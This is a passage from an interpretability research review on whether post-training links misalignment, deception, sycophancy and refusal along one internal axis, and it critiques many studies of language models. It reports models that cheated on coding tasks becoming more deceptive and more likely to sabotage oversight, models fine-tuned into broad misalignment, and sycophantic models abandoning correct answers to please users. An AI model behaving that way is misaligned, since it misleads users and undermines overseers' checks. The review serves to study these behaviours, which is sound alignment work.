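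A single direction may also be too simple an explanation for advice datasets. Wang and colleagues analysed GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, each with its own direction. They found ten features that could each increase misalignment in the original model and reduce it in misaligned copies. The strongest, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined.

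### Models without safety training, and base models

The common structure seems to exist before the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers under two kinds of system prompt, one presenting the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The activation differences gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code and extreme sports. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.51.

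This overlap is far above chance, even if the activations vary mainly along 100 directions, which would raise the chance level from the 0.0008 that Nadaf uses to about 0.04. But all four domains used the same contrast between recklessness and caution, so the result shows that one trait looks similar across domains but doesn't establish whether different traits look alike.

Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time. However, removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the removal may have prevented the model from playing any bad character, rather than breaking a link between different kinds of bad behaviour.

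The model was already post-trained, so Nadaf leaves open whether the subspace came from pretraining or post-training. The subspace has an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the Assistant Axis, so a post-training origin remains plausible.

Emergent misalignment does not require safety training. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned this version about as much as it misaligned the ordinary one. When they used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers, a helpful-only version of the reasoning model o3-mini became more misaligned than the safety-trained version.

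But helpful-only models have still been post-trained. OpenAI filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of GPT-4o's post-training data, then used a reward model to train the model to answer every query. This still teaches it to act as an assistant, and the reward model may well have penalised false or rude answers to ordinary questions. The experiment rules out refusal training as the only cause of the link between bad behaviours, but the link could still come entirely from post-training.

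Another possibility is that narrow fine-tuning partly undoes post-training. The common direction would then run from the assistant back towards the base model, and post-training would have created it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). It also cites a 2025 finding that the activations of misaligned models become more like those of the base model. But the paper acknowledges that better-aligned models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

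*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned models with the pretrained model. It scored the harmlessness of each model's answers to 1,414 ordinary questions and 320 designed to test for harmful behaviour. On each set, the average correlation between the pretrained and misaligned models' scores was about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in the misaligned models' scores. Random variation in the answers probably lowers this figure somewhat, but a return to the pretrained model's behaviour still seems to explain only a small part of which questions the misaligned models answer harmfully.

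The most direct test of whether post-training is needed to link the bad behaviours is to run the narrow fine-tuning on a base model. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Betley's team as evidence that emergent misalignment can also appear in a pretrained model. If it can, post-training isn't needed for the link, although it might still strengthen it.

The link between bad behaviours doesn't seem to depend much on stories about dangerous AI or other portrayals of AI in the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose pretraining data portrayed AI differently. After post-training, all four became misaligned on each of three narrow datasets, including the model with extra examples of well-behaved AI. The link could still come from the far larger amount of pretraining text about people.

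### Antisocial traits without deception

Some bad traits can increase in a post-trained model while deception stays the same. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B Instruct towards psychology's "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They had the model respond to 140 questionnaire items, once as a ruthless character and once as a kind one. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that differed most between the two, and amplified the top three, which were labelled manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences.

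On 12 everyday dilemmas, the steered model's average score rose from 1.38 to 2.15 out of 5, where higher scores mean worse conduct. It became more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage and to retaliate for a public insult. On an empathy questionnaire, its callousness score rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while its score for recognising emotions fell only slightly. But its score stayed at the minimum of 1 on two dilemmas about deception, letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer. Steering also didn't make the model lie more often in a game where it could mislead a trusting partner.

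The game is weak evidence because it may not detect a greater willingness to lie. Even a system prompt that described the model as "a deeply Machiavellian person" did not change its choices there. The two deception dilemmas are more informative. The same prompt raised the average over all 12 dilemmas to 4.83, which is only possible if both deception scores rose to at least 3. The model could therefore give deceptive answers to these dilemmas, but the steering didn't make it do so.

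Two items are very few, and the distinction is less clear for others. The steered model also became more willing to let a misunderstanding continue when the model benefited, and to endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Berg and Lulla do not count either as deception, but both involve leaving someone with a false belief. They also report a very large standardised effect for the dilemmas (d = 10.62), but the actual change was less than one point on a five-point scale. The standardised effect is so large mostly because the answers varied little over five runs with the same questions.

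Each feature also affected different behaviours when amplified alone. The manipulation feature increased exploitation but not aggression or callousness, whereas the feature for acting without consequences increased aggression and callousness. Berg and Lulla argue that the features reinforce one another, saying that their combined effect on the dilemmas exceeded the sum of their separate effects. But on average, the separate effects add up to 0.85 points and the combined effect was only 0.77, which doesn't support this.

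One explanation they suggest is that safety training has specifically protected the model against deception. If so, post-training separated deception from other antisocial traits, the opposite of what the merging hypothesis predicts. But they tested only a post-trained model, and the traits may have been just as separate before post-training.

Wang and colleagues found the reverse pattern in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned. A single axis from assistant to villain would not produce both this pattern and the earlier one, in which deception stayed low while other bad traits increased. However, the two studies used different models and different tests of deception.

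## Sycophancy and other kinds of falsehood after post-training

Using the truth probes described earlier, Ying and colleagues found that sycophantic lies in Llama models resemble other falsehoods less after post-training than before it. This is the clearest published result against the merging hypothesis, but it is not fully secure, because the paper doesn't specify whose answers the base models were given and because sycophancy may not be a single trait.

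### Sycophantic lies in Llama and Qwen

To build the sycophancy data, the team first asked a model multiple-choice science and maths questions and recorded its answers. They then asked each question again, adding a short biography of an expert user, such as a Stanford physics professor, and the user's preferred answer. Suppose the model first chose A. If the user prefers D and the model now answers D, its new answer is a sycophantic lie. The matching honest example has the same question and biography, but the user prefers A and the model answers A. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't separate them just by detecting agreement.

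Llama 3.3 70B Instruct gave in to the user in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when its first answer was confident or correct. A model that abandons a wrong answer may end up giving a true one, so the choice of questions matters. The team kept the questions on which the model was confident, and got similar results using only those it had first answered correctly.

They then trained probes on plain true and false statements and tested them on the sycophancy data. The paper's main text lists definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements in the training set, but a caption also includes ethical ones. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B. In the post-trained versions, it was 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B. By the approximate formula given earlier, the Mahalanobis cosine fell from about 0.4 to about 0.2, so the two directions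 went from weakly related to almost unrelated.

Probes trained on sycophantic lies also transferred less well to plain statements after post-training, and the similarity between the probe directions fell in all three Llama pairs tested, including a 3B model. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain this, because the best layer was the same in the base and post-trained versions of each model.

The Qwen results are much less convincing because the drop in Qwen2.5 14B and 7B appeared only with far stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small. The team set it to 1 instead of 0.0001, the value they had chosen by tuning probes on the post-trained Llama 70B. The higher setting may well be better for Qwen, because stronger regularisation makes a probe rely less on quirks of its training examples.

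Greater separation does not rule out a direction that works for all kinds of falsehood. The joint probe described earlier came from the post-trained Llama 70B and detected sycophantic lies well.

### Whose answers the base models read

All the models received the same plain statements, most of which Gemini 3 Pro generated. Ying and colleagues instead sampled the sycophantic answers from the model under study, but they don't say whether each base model received its own answers or those of its post-trained version.

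Base models probably give in to misleading cues too rarely to supply their own examples of sycophancy. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the base and post-trained versions of five models identical multiple-choice questions, with and without a misleading cue. The seven kinds of cue included a user suggesting a wrong answer and a set of worked examples with wrong answers. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B abandoned a correct answer for the suggested one about 5,950 times, compared with 11 times for its base version. The expert biographies in Ying's data may be more persuasive than these cues, but it seems more likely that the base models were given answers generated by the post-trained ones.

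If so, the two AUROCs measure somewhat different things. The labels mark whether the post-trained model contradicted its own earlier answer. The base model never gave an earlier answer, so for it a sycophantic lie is mostly a wrong answer to a science question, and a probe trained on false statements should detect some of those. The AUROC of 0.74 would then reflect how a base model represents another model's falsehoods, while the 0.62 and 0.59 would reflect how post-trained models represent their own.

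Some of the drop could therefore come from a difference in who wrote the text. Post-trained models process their own text differently from other text, as the earlier comparison of reading and writing showed. A related hypothesis, mentioned on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, is that lie detectors generalise poorly because they learn the wrong features from lies the model did not write itself. But Ying's probes for plain statements transferred to some existing deception tests in which the post-trained Llama 70B had also written the answers. Authorship alone therefore does not prevent transfer, though it may reduce it.

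A simple check would be to have the post-trained Llama 8B read sycophantic answers written by another model. If the AUROC rose from 0.59 to about 0.74, authorship would explain the drop, but if it stayed near 0.59, post-training would be the better explanation. Even without this check, the result is evidence against merging in Llama, since nothing in it suggests that sycophantic lies moved closer to other falsehoods.

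If each base model did read its own answers, the comparison has other problems, because the few questions on which a base model gives in are probably unusual and would differ from those in the post-trained model's data.

### Does the separation make models sycophantic?

Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic than base models. This is plausible because, if a model doesn't represent giving in to a user as a kind of falsehood, whatever discourages it from stating falsehoods may not stop it from giving in.

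There is some evidence from the attention heads of Gemma 3 4B that sycophancy is distinct from falsehood in general. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) trained one set of probes to detect true answers and another to detect when the model drops a correct answer after a user doubts it. If sycophancy were simply falsehood, the truth and sycophancy directions would be nearly opposite, with a cosine close to −1. The cosine averaged −0.22, with a spread of 0.12, though noise in the probes would also bring it closer to zero. The 32 best heads for each probe overlapped by 32%, compared with about 12% expected by chance among the model's 272 heads, so the two behaviours seem partly related.

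Steering along the truth direction made Gemma's answers more accurate but left its sycophancy rate unchanged. Steering along the sycophancy direction lowered the rate from 40.7% to 34.4%. These percentages match a test set of 164 questions, in which the model gave up 35 of 86 correct answers before steering and 31 of 90 after. A difference of four answers could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that the two directions have separate effects. Sycophancy steering had a much clearer effect in Llama 3.2 3B, where the rate fell from 51.7% to 25.0%, but the comparison with truth steering covers only Gemma.

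Even if the premise is right, Ying's evidence is only that geometry and behaviour both differ between base and post-trained models. Post-training also changes many other things. The greater separation might cause sycophancy or result from it, or both might come from some other effect of the training data.

The results for Qwen2.5 7B cast some doubt on the suggestion. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the base version gave in to misleading cues 5,580 times and the post-trained version about 3,680 times. This is one of the pairs in which Ying's team found greater separation after post-training, at least with strong regularisation. If separation were the main cause of sycophancy, the post-trained version should have given in more often. The results don't refute the suggestion, because the counts combine seven kinds of cue, some of which involve no user opinion.

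Later work involving two members of Ying's team identifies a cause of sycophancy without measuring this geometry. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that when a user challenged a correct answer, Olmo 3 7B gave it up 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. In much of the DPO data, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one.

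The team then trained the SFT model on this part of the data alone, which gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained most of the variation in the resulting models (R² = 0.76).

The data contained no clear examples of sycophancy. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn, and preferred answers agreed with the user about as often as rejected ones did (5.9% and 6.4%). Blank and colleagues conclude that the model learned sycophancy from small differences spread across many ordinary answers. Shapira's team proposed a different mechanism, in which preference judgements reward agreement directly.

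These models offer a much better test of Ying's suggestion than a base model and its chat version. The 35% and 0.6% models have the same starting point, prompts and training method, and differ only in which teacher's answers count as better. If the separation of sycophancy from other falsehoods leads to sycophantic behavior, that separation should be greater in the 35% model. If the geometry is the same in both, something else must explain the behavior.

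Direct interventions can also help identify causes. *Belief Without Justification* (2026) changed sycophancy in ten of eleven instruction-tuned models by editing a single weight matrix. Its abstract reports that compressing the matrix's dominant directions lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, while amplifying them raised it by 18 points on neutral prompts. This shows that the weights affect sycophancy, but not that sycophancy is affected by the distance between its direction and those of other falsehoods.

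### When sycophancy appears in training

Ying's suggestion also assumes that post-training makes models more sycophantic, which isn't always true. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 series of open models through 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. They found that most models already yielded to users before post-training, which then increased or decreased the tendency.

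Their test uses short moral accounts. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then have the user state an opinion, challenge the answer or make a neutral remark. They measure how much the user's opposing opinion raises the probability that the model reverses the verdict, compared with the neutral remark. This control is important because models often reverse the verdict even after a neutral remark. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B did so 46% of the time on average.

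The point at which yielding appears varies between models:

- In Olmo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the probability of reversal by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 59 points only 2,000 steps into midtraining, which introduces instruction data.
- K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first public checkpoint and showed no clear trend through the rest of pretraining.
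- Apertus 8B yielded little until SFT, which raised the effect from 10 to 27 points.

Across 29 of the series, the median change between the base model and the released one was 11 points, in either direction. In Olmo 3 7B, post-training lowered the effect in the Instruct version and raised it in the Think version, by about 15 points or less. The large rise during midtraining supports the earlier warning about comparisons that start from the Olmo 3 base model.

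These results seem to conflict with those of Gupta and colleagues, whose base models mostly resisted misleading cues. The results probably differ because Gupta's team counted only cases where a model gave up its own correct answer, while Huang and Cai supplied the first verdict, often on questions where the model may have had no firm view. Huang and Cai also cite another 2026 study in which base models rarely gave up their own correct answers after a bare challenge, though post-trained models did. Models may therefore start following users' opinions in pretraining but learn to give up correct answers mainly in post-training.

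The base models' activations are consistent with this. Gupta's team tested whether a base model's activations could predict the questions on which its post-trained version would give in. For answers suggested by the user, the AUROC averaged 0.70 across four model families, compared with 0.54 when the team removed the suggestion from the prompt. For five other cues, it averaged 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it. Base models' activations thus seem to reflect a user's suggestion, although the models usually don't act on it.

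The directions from these base models had cosines of only 0.04 to 0.10 with those from the post-trained models. These low cosines are weak evidence of a change in direction, because probes with an AUROC near 0.5 are mostly noise and would produce low cosines anyway. In Olmo 2 7B, the largest change came with SFT, when the share of known answers the model gave up rose from 5.3% to 57.7%. The directions after SFT had an average cosine of 0.83 with those in the final model.

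Post-training has a more consistent effect on which questions a model reverses its answer on. Hermes 3 and Meta's Instruct model both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base. In the peanut case, an opposing opinion raised the probability of reversal from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model.

Huang and Cai predicted how strongly an opposing opinion would affect a released model's verdict on each question. They first accounted for how readily the earlier checkpoint reversed each verdict without pressure. For six released models, adding the base model's pattern of yielding removed at most 15% of the remaining prediction error. Adding the pattern from the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% to 98%, while the pattern from the best alternative model trained from the same base removed up to 44%.

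If researchers compute each model's sycophancy direction from the questions on which that model gives in to the user, the base and post-trained directions will come from different questions. Some of the difference between the directions will then reflect subject matter instead of sycophancy.

### Several kinds of sycophancy

A sycophancy direction also depends on which kind of sycophancy the researchers use. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared factual and opinion sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, the assistant corrects a false claim, then accepts it when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, it takes a neutral position, then adopts the user's view.

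The team used 1,000 conversations, half of them sycophantic, for each kind in each model. The two kinds had nearly the same direction in the post-trained Gemma 3 12B but not in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the factual and opinion directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual probe tested on factual sycophancy (AUROC) | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe tested on opinion sycophancy (AUROC) | 0.91 | 0.61 |
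| Opinion probe tested on opinion sycophancy (AUROC) | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe tested on factual sycophancy (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Both probes transferred better than chance, and steering transferred in part, so the negative cosine in Llama does not mean that opinion and factual sycophancy are opposites. The opinion direction changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 11 percentage points, half as much as the factual direction did. The factual direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 19 points, compared with 59 for the opinion direction.

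Some of the agreement in Gemma may come from wording, because each model wrote its own final replies. In Genadi and colleagues' examples, the smaller Gemma 3 4B often opens with a phrase such as "You're right to question me!" If the 12B model uses the same openings for facts and opinions, they would contribute to both directions. Baez and colleagues balanced the length of the conversations but acknowledge that other surface differences may remain. They tested no base models, so the contrast between Gemma and Llama could come from pretraining or post-training.

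Sycophantic agreement is also hard to separate from sincere agreement. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct both sides of 25 topics. The model tended to agree both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, which Buchan counts as sycophancy. It agreed that the Earth is round but not that it is flat.

Buchan found that sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different subspaces, with a similarity of 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. But the sycophantic items were mostly about tastes and the factual ones about science, so the difference could partly reflect topic. Steering from agreement towards disagreement reduced sycophantic agreement by 89% and agreement with established facts by 14%. Buchan computed the steering direction from all kinds of agreement together, so it was likely to affect both.

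In Gupta's study, the similarity between the directions for different misleading cues also varies between models. In the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B, the directions for four of the cues had cosines of 0.72 to 0.85 with one another, but the same four did not form a distinct group in Llama 3.1 8B or Olmo 2 7B. The directions for a user's suggestion and a made-up earlier answer from the assistant, which both push the model towards a particular answer, had a cosine of 0.40 in Gemma 2 9B and −0.25 in Llama. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach different conclusions about how far sycophancy is from deception or toxicity because they elicited sycophancy in different ways.

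## Directions that turn relative to refusal and safety

In Llama 3 8B, instruction tuning turned two directions slightly further from a safety direction. One separates text that attributes minds to animals, machines and natural objects from text that denies they have minds. The other separates claims to be conscious from denials. This is probably the closest published result to a merger of directions, because both turned away from the safety direction. But neither represents deception, sycophancy or toxicity, and on average they turned by 10 degrees or less.

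### Mind attribution and safety

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) extracted four directions from both the base and the post-trained model. For the safety direction, they paired each of 260 harmful requests with a refusal ("I can't help with that request") and with a compliant opening ("Sure, I can help with that"), then subtracted the compliant mean from the refusing mean. Both sets contain the same requests, so this direction mostly reflects the response rather than the topic.

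The other three directions come from pairs of answers on other subjects. The table gives each direction's angle to the safety direction, averaged over the layers.

| Direction | Contrast | Base model | Post-trained model | Change in cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind attribution | Affirming or denying, for example, that the average robot is conscious | 100° | 110° | −0.173 |
| Consciousness | Claiming or denying one's own consciousness | 94° | 100° | −0.096 |
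| Theory of mind | Correct or incorrect inferences about what a character thinks or wants | 86° | 86° | +0.001 |

An angle above 90° means that a direction points partly away from refusal. The share of the mind-attribution direction's squared length that lies along the safety direction grew from about 3% to about 12%. The other 88% is perpendicular to the safety direction, so Kim and colleagues go too far in concluding that safety training makes the model represent mind attribution as if it were unsafe compliance. At layer 14, which the team chose for steering, the angle for consciousness grew only from 96° to 99°.

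A placebo test strengthens the mind-attribution result. It kept the same subjects but replaced the mental attributes with physical or functional ones, such as a robot's durability or a cheetah's speed. The cosine between this placebo direction and safety changed by +0.036, which was not significant (p = 0.23), so talk of robots and animals doesn't explain the turn. The wording of the answers probably doesn't explain it either, because the negatives that refusals and denials share, such as "can't" and "don't", should affect the placebo as well.

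The consciousness direction has no such placebo, although it has a greater need for one, because its denials include sentences such as "As a large language model I am not sentient", which resemble post-trained models' refusals in wording. The two directions may have turned because post-training taught the model to say both kinds of thing. If so, they gained a component for what the assistant would or wouldn't say. The merging hypothesis requires a shared component of this sort, although this one has little to do with good and bad.

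The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the team treated the 32 layers as separate observations, which gave t = −7.49 for mind attribution and t = −14.02 for consciousness. Each layer adds to the output of the one before, so neighbouring layers give similar results. If the shifts in neighbouring layers had a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation faded steadily with distance, the 32 layers would be equivalent to only about two independent observations. The t-value for mind attribution would then shrink to about −2. The same problem affects the comparison between mind attribution and the placebo (t = −5.18). Resampling the questions and recomputing the directions would better estimate the uncertainty.

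Unequal reliability could also contribute, but it is unlikely to explain the whole change for mind attribution. The cosine roughly doubled. For reliability alone to explain this, the product of the two reliabilities would have to be about four times as high in the post-trained model, even though both models processed the same text.

The geometric analysis also covers only one pair of models, the base and post-trained versions of Llama. The team measured behaviour in two Gemma 2 models too, but left them out of this analysis because the team didn't have their base versions. Other researchers could fill this gap, since the teams led by Cho and Du both used the base version of Gemma 2 9B. This would be worth doing because removing the refusal direction made all three post-trained models attribute more mind to non-human things, but the increase was smallest in Llama for every category.

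### Did the two mind directions converge?

The mind-attribution and consciousness directions merge only if they move closer to each other. Moving further from safety is not enough, because two directions that are each 110° from safety can be anywhere from 0° to 140° apart.

Kim and colleagues give only one cosine between the two directions, about 0.26 "at baseline". This probably refers to the base model, though elsewhere in the paper "baseline" means the post-trained model without any intervention. Without a second value, we can't tell whether the directions converged.

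The reported angles do show how much the turn away from safety would contribute by itself. If *a* and *b* are the two directions' cosines with safety, and *r* is the cosine between the parts of them that are perpendicular to safety, then

cosine between the two directions = *a* × *b* + √(1 − *a*²) × √(1 − *b*²) × *r*

In the base model, *a* is −0.17 and *b* is −0.07, so a cosine of 0.26 gives *r* = 0.25. If *r* stayed the same while *a* fell to −0.34 and *b* to −0.17, the cosine would rise to 0.29. This increase of 0.03 is very small, and a rise or fall in *r* could easily change the cosine by more. The calculation is approximate because it uses angles averaged over layers.

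### A template for deception, sycophancy and toxicity

The design is still a good starting point for the three traits because it avoids several of the problems described earlier. Both models read the same text, each direction has its own opposite, and the team measured every layer. The design also included a direction that could plausibly have stayed fixed and a placebo matched on subject.

For deception, researchers could write pairs of honest and deceptive answers about topics such as product recalls. The placebo would use two honest answers about the same recalls that differ in something harmless, such as whether they give the date or the model number first. Sycophancy and toxicity would have their own pairs and placebos. Researchers should report the three cosines between the traits in each model as the main result and the angles to safety as a supplement. As in the earlier comparison,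 a second run should use text from each model.

A result as small as Kim's would be hard to detect. Suppose all three trait directions are 100° from the safety direction in the base model and 110° from it after post-training, and their components perpendicular to safety are orthogonal to one another in both models. The cosine between any two traits would then rise from 0.03 to 0.12. Detecting that increase would require reliable estimates of the directions and several pairs of base and post-trained models.

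### Harmfulness and refusal

Refusal is a plausible shared axis because models learn to refuse many kinds of bad requests. Post-training also seems to build most of the refusal direction. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found a cosine of only 0.155 between the refusal direction in post-trained Olmo 3 7B and its closest counterpart in the base model.

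Refusing a request involves at least two steps, recognising that it is harmful and deciding not to comply. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that post-trained models represent these separately. In *HARC* (2026), Chua, Wu and colleagues examined this separation in post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families, comparing 300 harmful prompts with 300 harmless ones. The difference in activations at the last token of the user's request gave the harmfulness direction, and the difference at a later token, where the chat format marks the end of the request, gave the refusal direction.

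The angle between the two directions depends on the model and the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were closely aligned around layer 12 and separated in the late layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, their cosine similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network.

Both directions come from the same prompts, so the separation may partly reflect the difference between the two tokens. The harmfulness direction is especially easy to contaminate. If most harmful prompts end in a word and most harmless ones in a question mark, the direction will include that difference. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the final token of the request largely explained the readings along a harm direction in 71 of 75 pretraining runs.

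Chua and colleagues also computed both directions from the first 32 tokens of the response, which avoids this problem:

harmfulness direction = harmful answers − benign answers

refusal direction = refusals − harmful answers

In Llama, the cosine between the response-side harmfulness and refusal directions was 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27. In Qwen, it was 0.42 and 0.69. The mean for harmful answers is added in computing one direction and subtracted in computing the other, which lowers the cosine, so the real overlap may be larger. Harmfulness and refusal reportedly separate on the response side in all five families, but Qwen's 0.69 is a substantial overlap.

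The same work also shows that fine-tuning can bring the harmfulness and refusal directions closer together when the objective encourages it. After both models were fine-tuned to activate the two directions jointly on harmful requests, the cosine between them rose in the trained layers and stayed higher in later ones. Ordinary preference optimisation has no term that encourages joint activation, so the result doesn't show that the directions merge by default.

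The measured overlap also depends on where researchers look. For gpt-oss-20b, Reblitz-Richardson reports a cosine of 0.16 between harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at a later point. When both directions came from the end of the request, the cosine was 0.98, but the two sets of examples overlapped so much that this was almost guaranteed. During the model's written reasoning, it was 0.49. (The last two figures use activations rescaled so that every dimension varies equally.)

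### Refusal and moral judgement

The refusal direction aligns only weakly with the models' moral judgements, which suggests that it isn't a general axis of good and bad. Reblitz-Richardson compared it with a direction that separates approving from disapproving judgements, using the token just before the answer begins. The cosine was 0.10 in Olmo 3 7B, 0.32 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B.

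These values are evidence against a single axis, but the low cosines in Olmo and Llama don't establish the active separation that the paper describes. Activations at this token have only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. Even with 15, two unrelated directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.26, so a value of 0.10 could easily occur by chance. The paper's chance baselines also show this, since 5% of comparisons with random directions exceeded 0.41 in Olmo and 0.51 in Llama.

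The models also differ in how much refusal depends on moral content. Reblitz-Richardson copied the activations for moral content between matched requests. In Olmo, this affected moral judgement much more than refusal, although the size of the gap is uncertain with 42 pairs. In Llama, it affected both about equally. Two models can therefore have similarly low cosines between refusal and moral judgement even when refusal depends on moral content much more in one of them.

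The moral directions turned by about 40 degrees between the Olmo 3 base model and its SFT version, and then stayed there. The number of effective dimensions in the model's representation of moral content did not change. This looks more like the directions turning together than several collapsing onto one, though measuring the angles between them would test this more directly.

### Refusal and character traits

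In post-trained models, the refusal direction doesn't separate bad traits from good ones, as it would if it lay along a villain axis. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, compared the refusal direction with several trait directions in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The sycophancy direction pointed away from refusal, but a direction for anti-LGBTQ views pointed towards it.

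Both have a plausible explanation. Sycophancy means going along with the user, which is the opposite of refusing. The refusal direction is derived from harmful and harmless requests, so it also reflects harmful content, including hostile views about a group. A toxicity direction might well point the same way. If so, sycophancy and toxicity would be on opposite sides of refusal, and refusal couldn't be an axis on which both count as bad.

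Good traits don't line up with refusal either. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for the Big Five personality traits. In Llama 3.1 8B, conscientiousness pointed away from refusal most strongly, and only neuroticism pointed towards it. A conscientious assistant completes its tasks, so this also makes more sense if the refusal axis runs from complying to declining. The five traits showed little sign of a strong common component, with an average pairwise cosine of about 0.08 in Gemma 3 27B, 0.09 in Llama, and 0.15 and 0.22 in two Qwen3.5 models. However, negative cosines between some traits lower these averages, and none of the five traits is simply good or bad.

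Even a direction for compliance is only weakly opposed to the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) defines compliance as the difference between a model told to answer every question fully and the same model told to be evasive and withhold information. At layer 20, the cosine between this direction and refusal was −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

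Zhong and Li describe these directions as approximately orthogonal. The cosines correspond to angles of about 100° and 106°, close to the angles that Kim and colleagues describe as opposition to safety. The two descriptions differ mostly in emphasis, since Kim's team was interested in the change from the base model.

The cosines are less negative than one would expect, given that several of the evasive instructions explicitly told the model to refuse. One likely reason is that this refusal direction, too, comes from harmful and harmless prompts, so it would largely reflect what the user asked for, while the compliance direction reflects how the model will respond. The cosine also depends on the layer. In Qwen, it was −0.03 at layer 12 and −0.34 at layer 28.

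The paper's chance baseline is also too lenient. It makes −0.18 look meaningful because cosines with a random direction were below 0.05. But the compliance and refusal directions both come from the last token of the prompt, close to where Reblitz-Richardson found very few effective dimensions in the same two models. If the random directions matched the spread of the activations there, the range of cosines expected by chance could be several times wider.

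Refusal may not be a single direction. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes earlier work that extracted separate directions for eleven categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering along any of these directions produced refusals about equally well, and they differed mainly in how the models worded the refusals. A trait's cosine with "refusal" may therefore depend on which kinds of request researchers use to extract the refusal direction.

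Zhong and Li also compared the refusal direction with the Assistant Axis, which runs from other characters towards the default assistant. Their cosine at layer 20 was −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen, and in Qwen it changed sign between layers. These cosines should be clearly positive if refusing harmful requests were central to what distinguishes the assistant from other characters. The true overlap could be larger, because the refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt and the Assistant Axis from the model's answers.

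## Whether the Assistant Axis is an axis of good and bad

The Assistant Axis mainly measures whether a model is answering as its default assistant or playing a character. Villains are towards the character end, but so are angels, bards and ghosts. Pushing a model towards the assistant end makes it less likely to give harmful answers, so the axis is partly related to good behaviour. However, the relation is too loose for the axis to be the single line from assistant to villain that the merging hypothesis describes.

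### How to build the axis

Lu and colleagues built the axis in three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles with the help of another language model, such as gamer, editor, oracle and ghost, with five instructions for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. A judge model then sorted the answers into full role-play, partial role-play and no role-play.

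The team averaged the activations over all answer tokens, separately for full and partial role-play, and dropped any set with fewer than ten answers. Each remaining average is a role vector, and each model had 377 to 463 of them.

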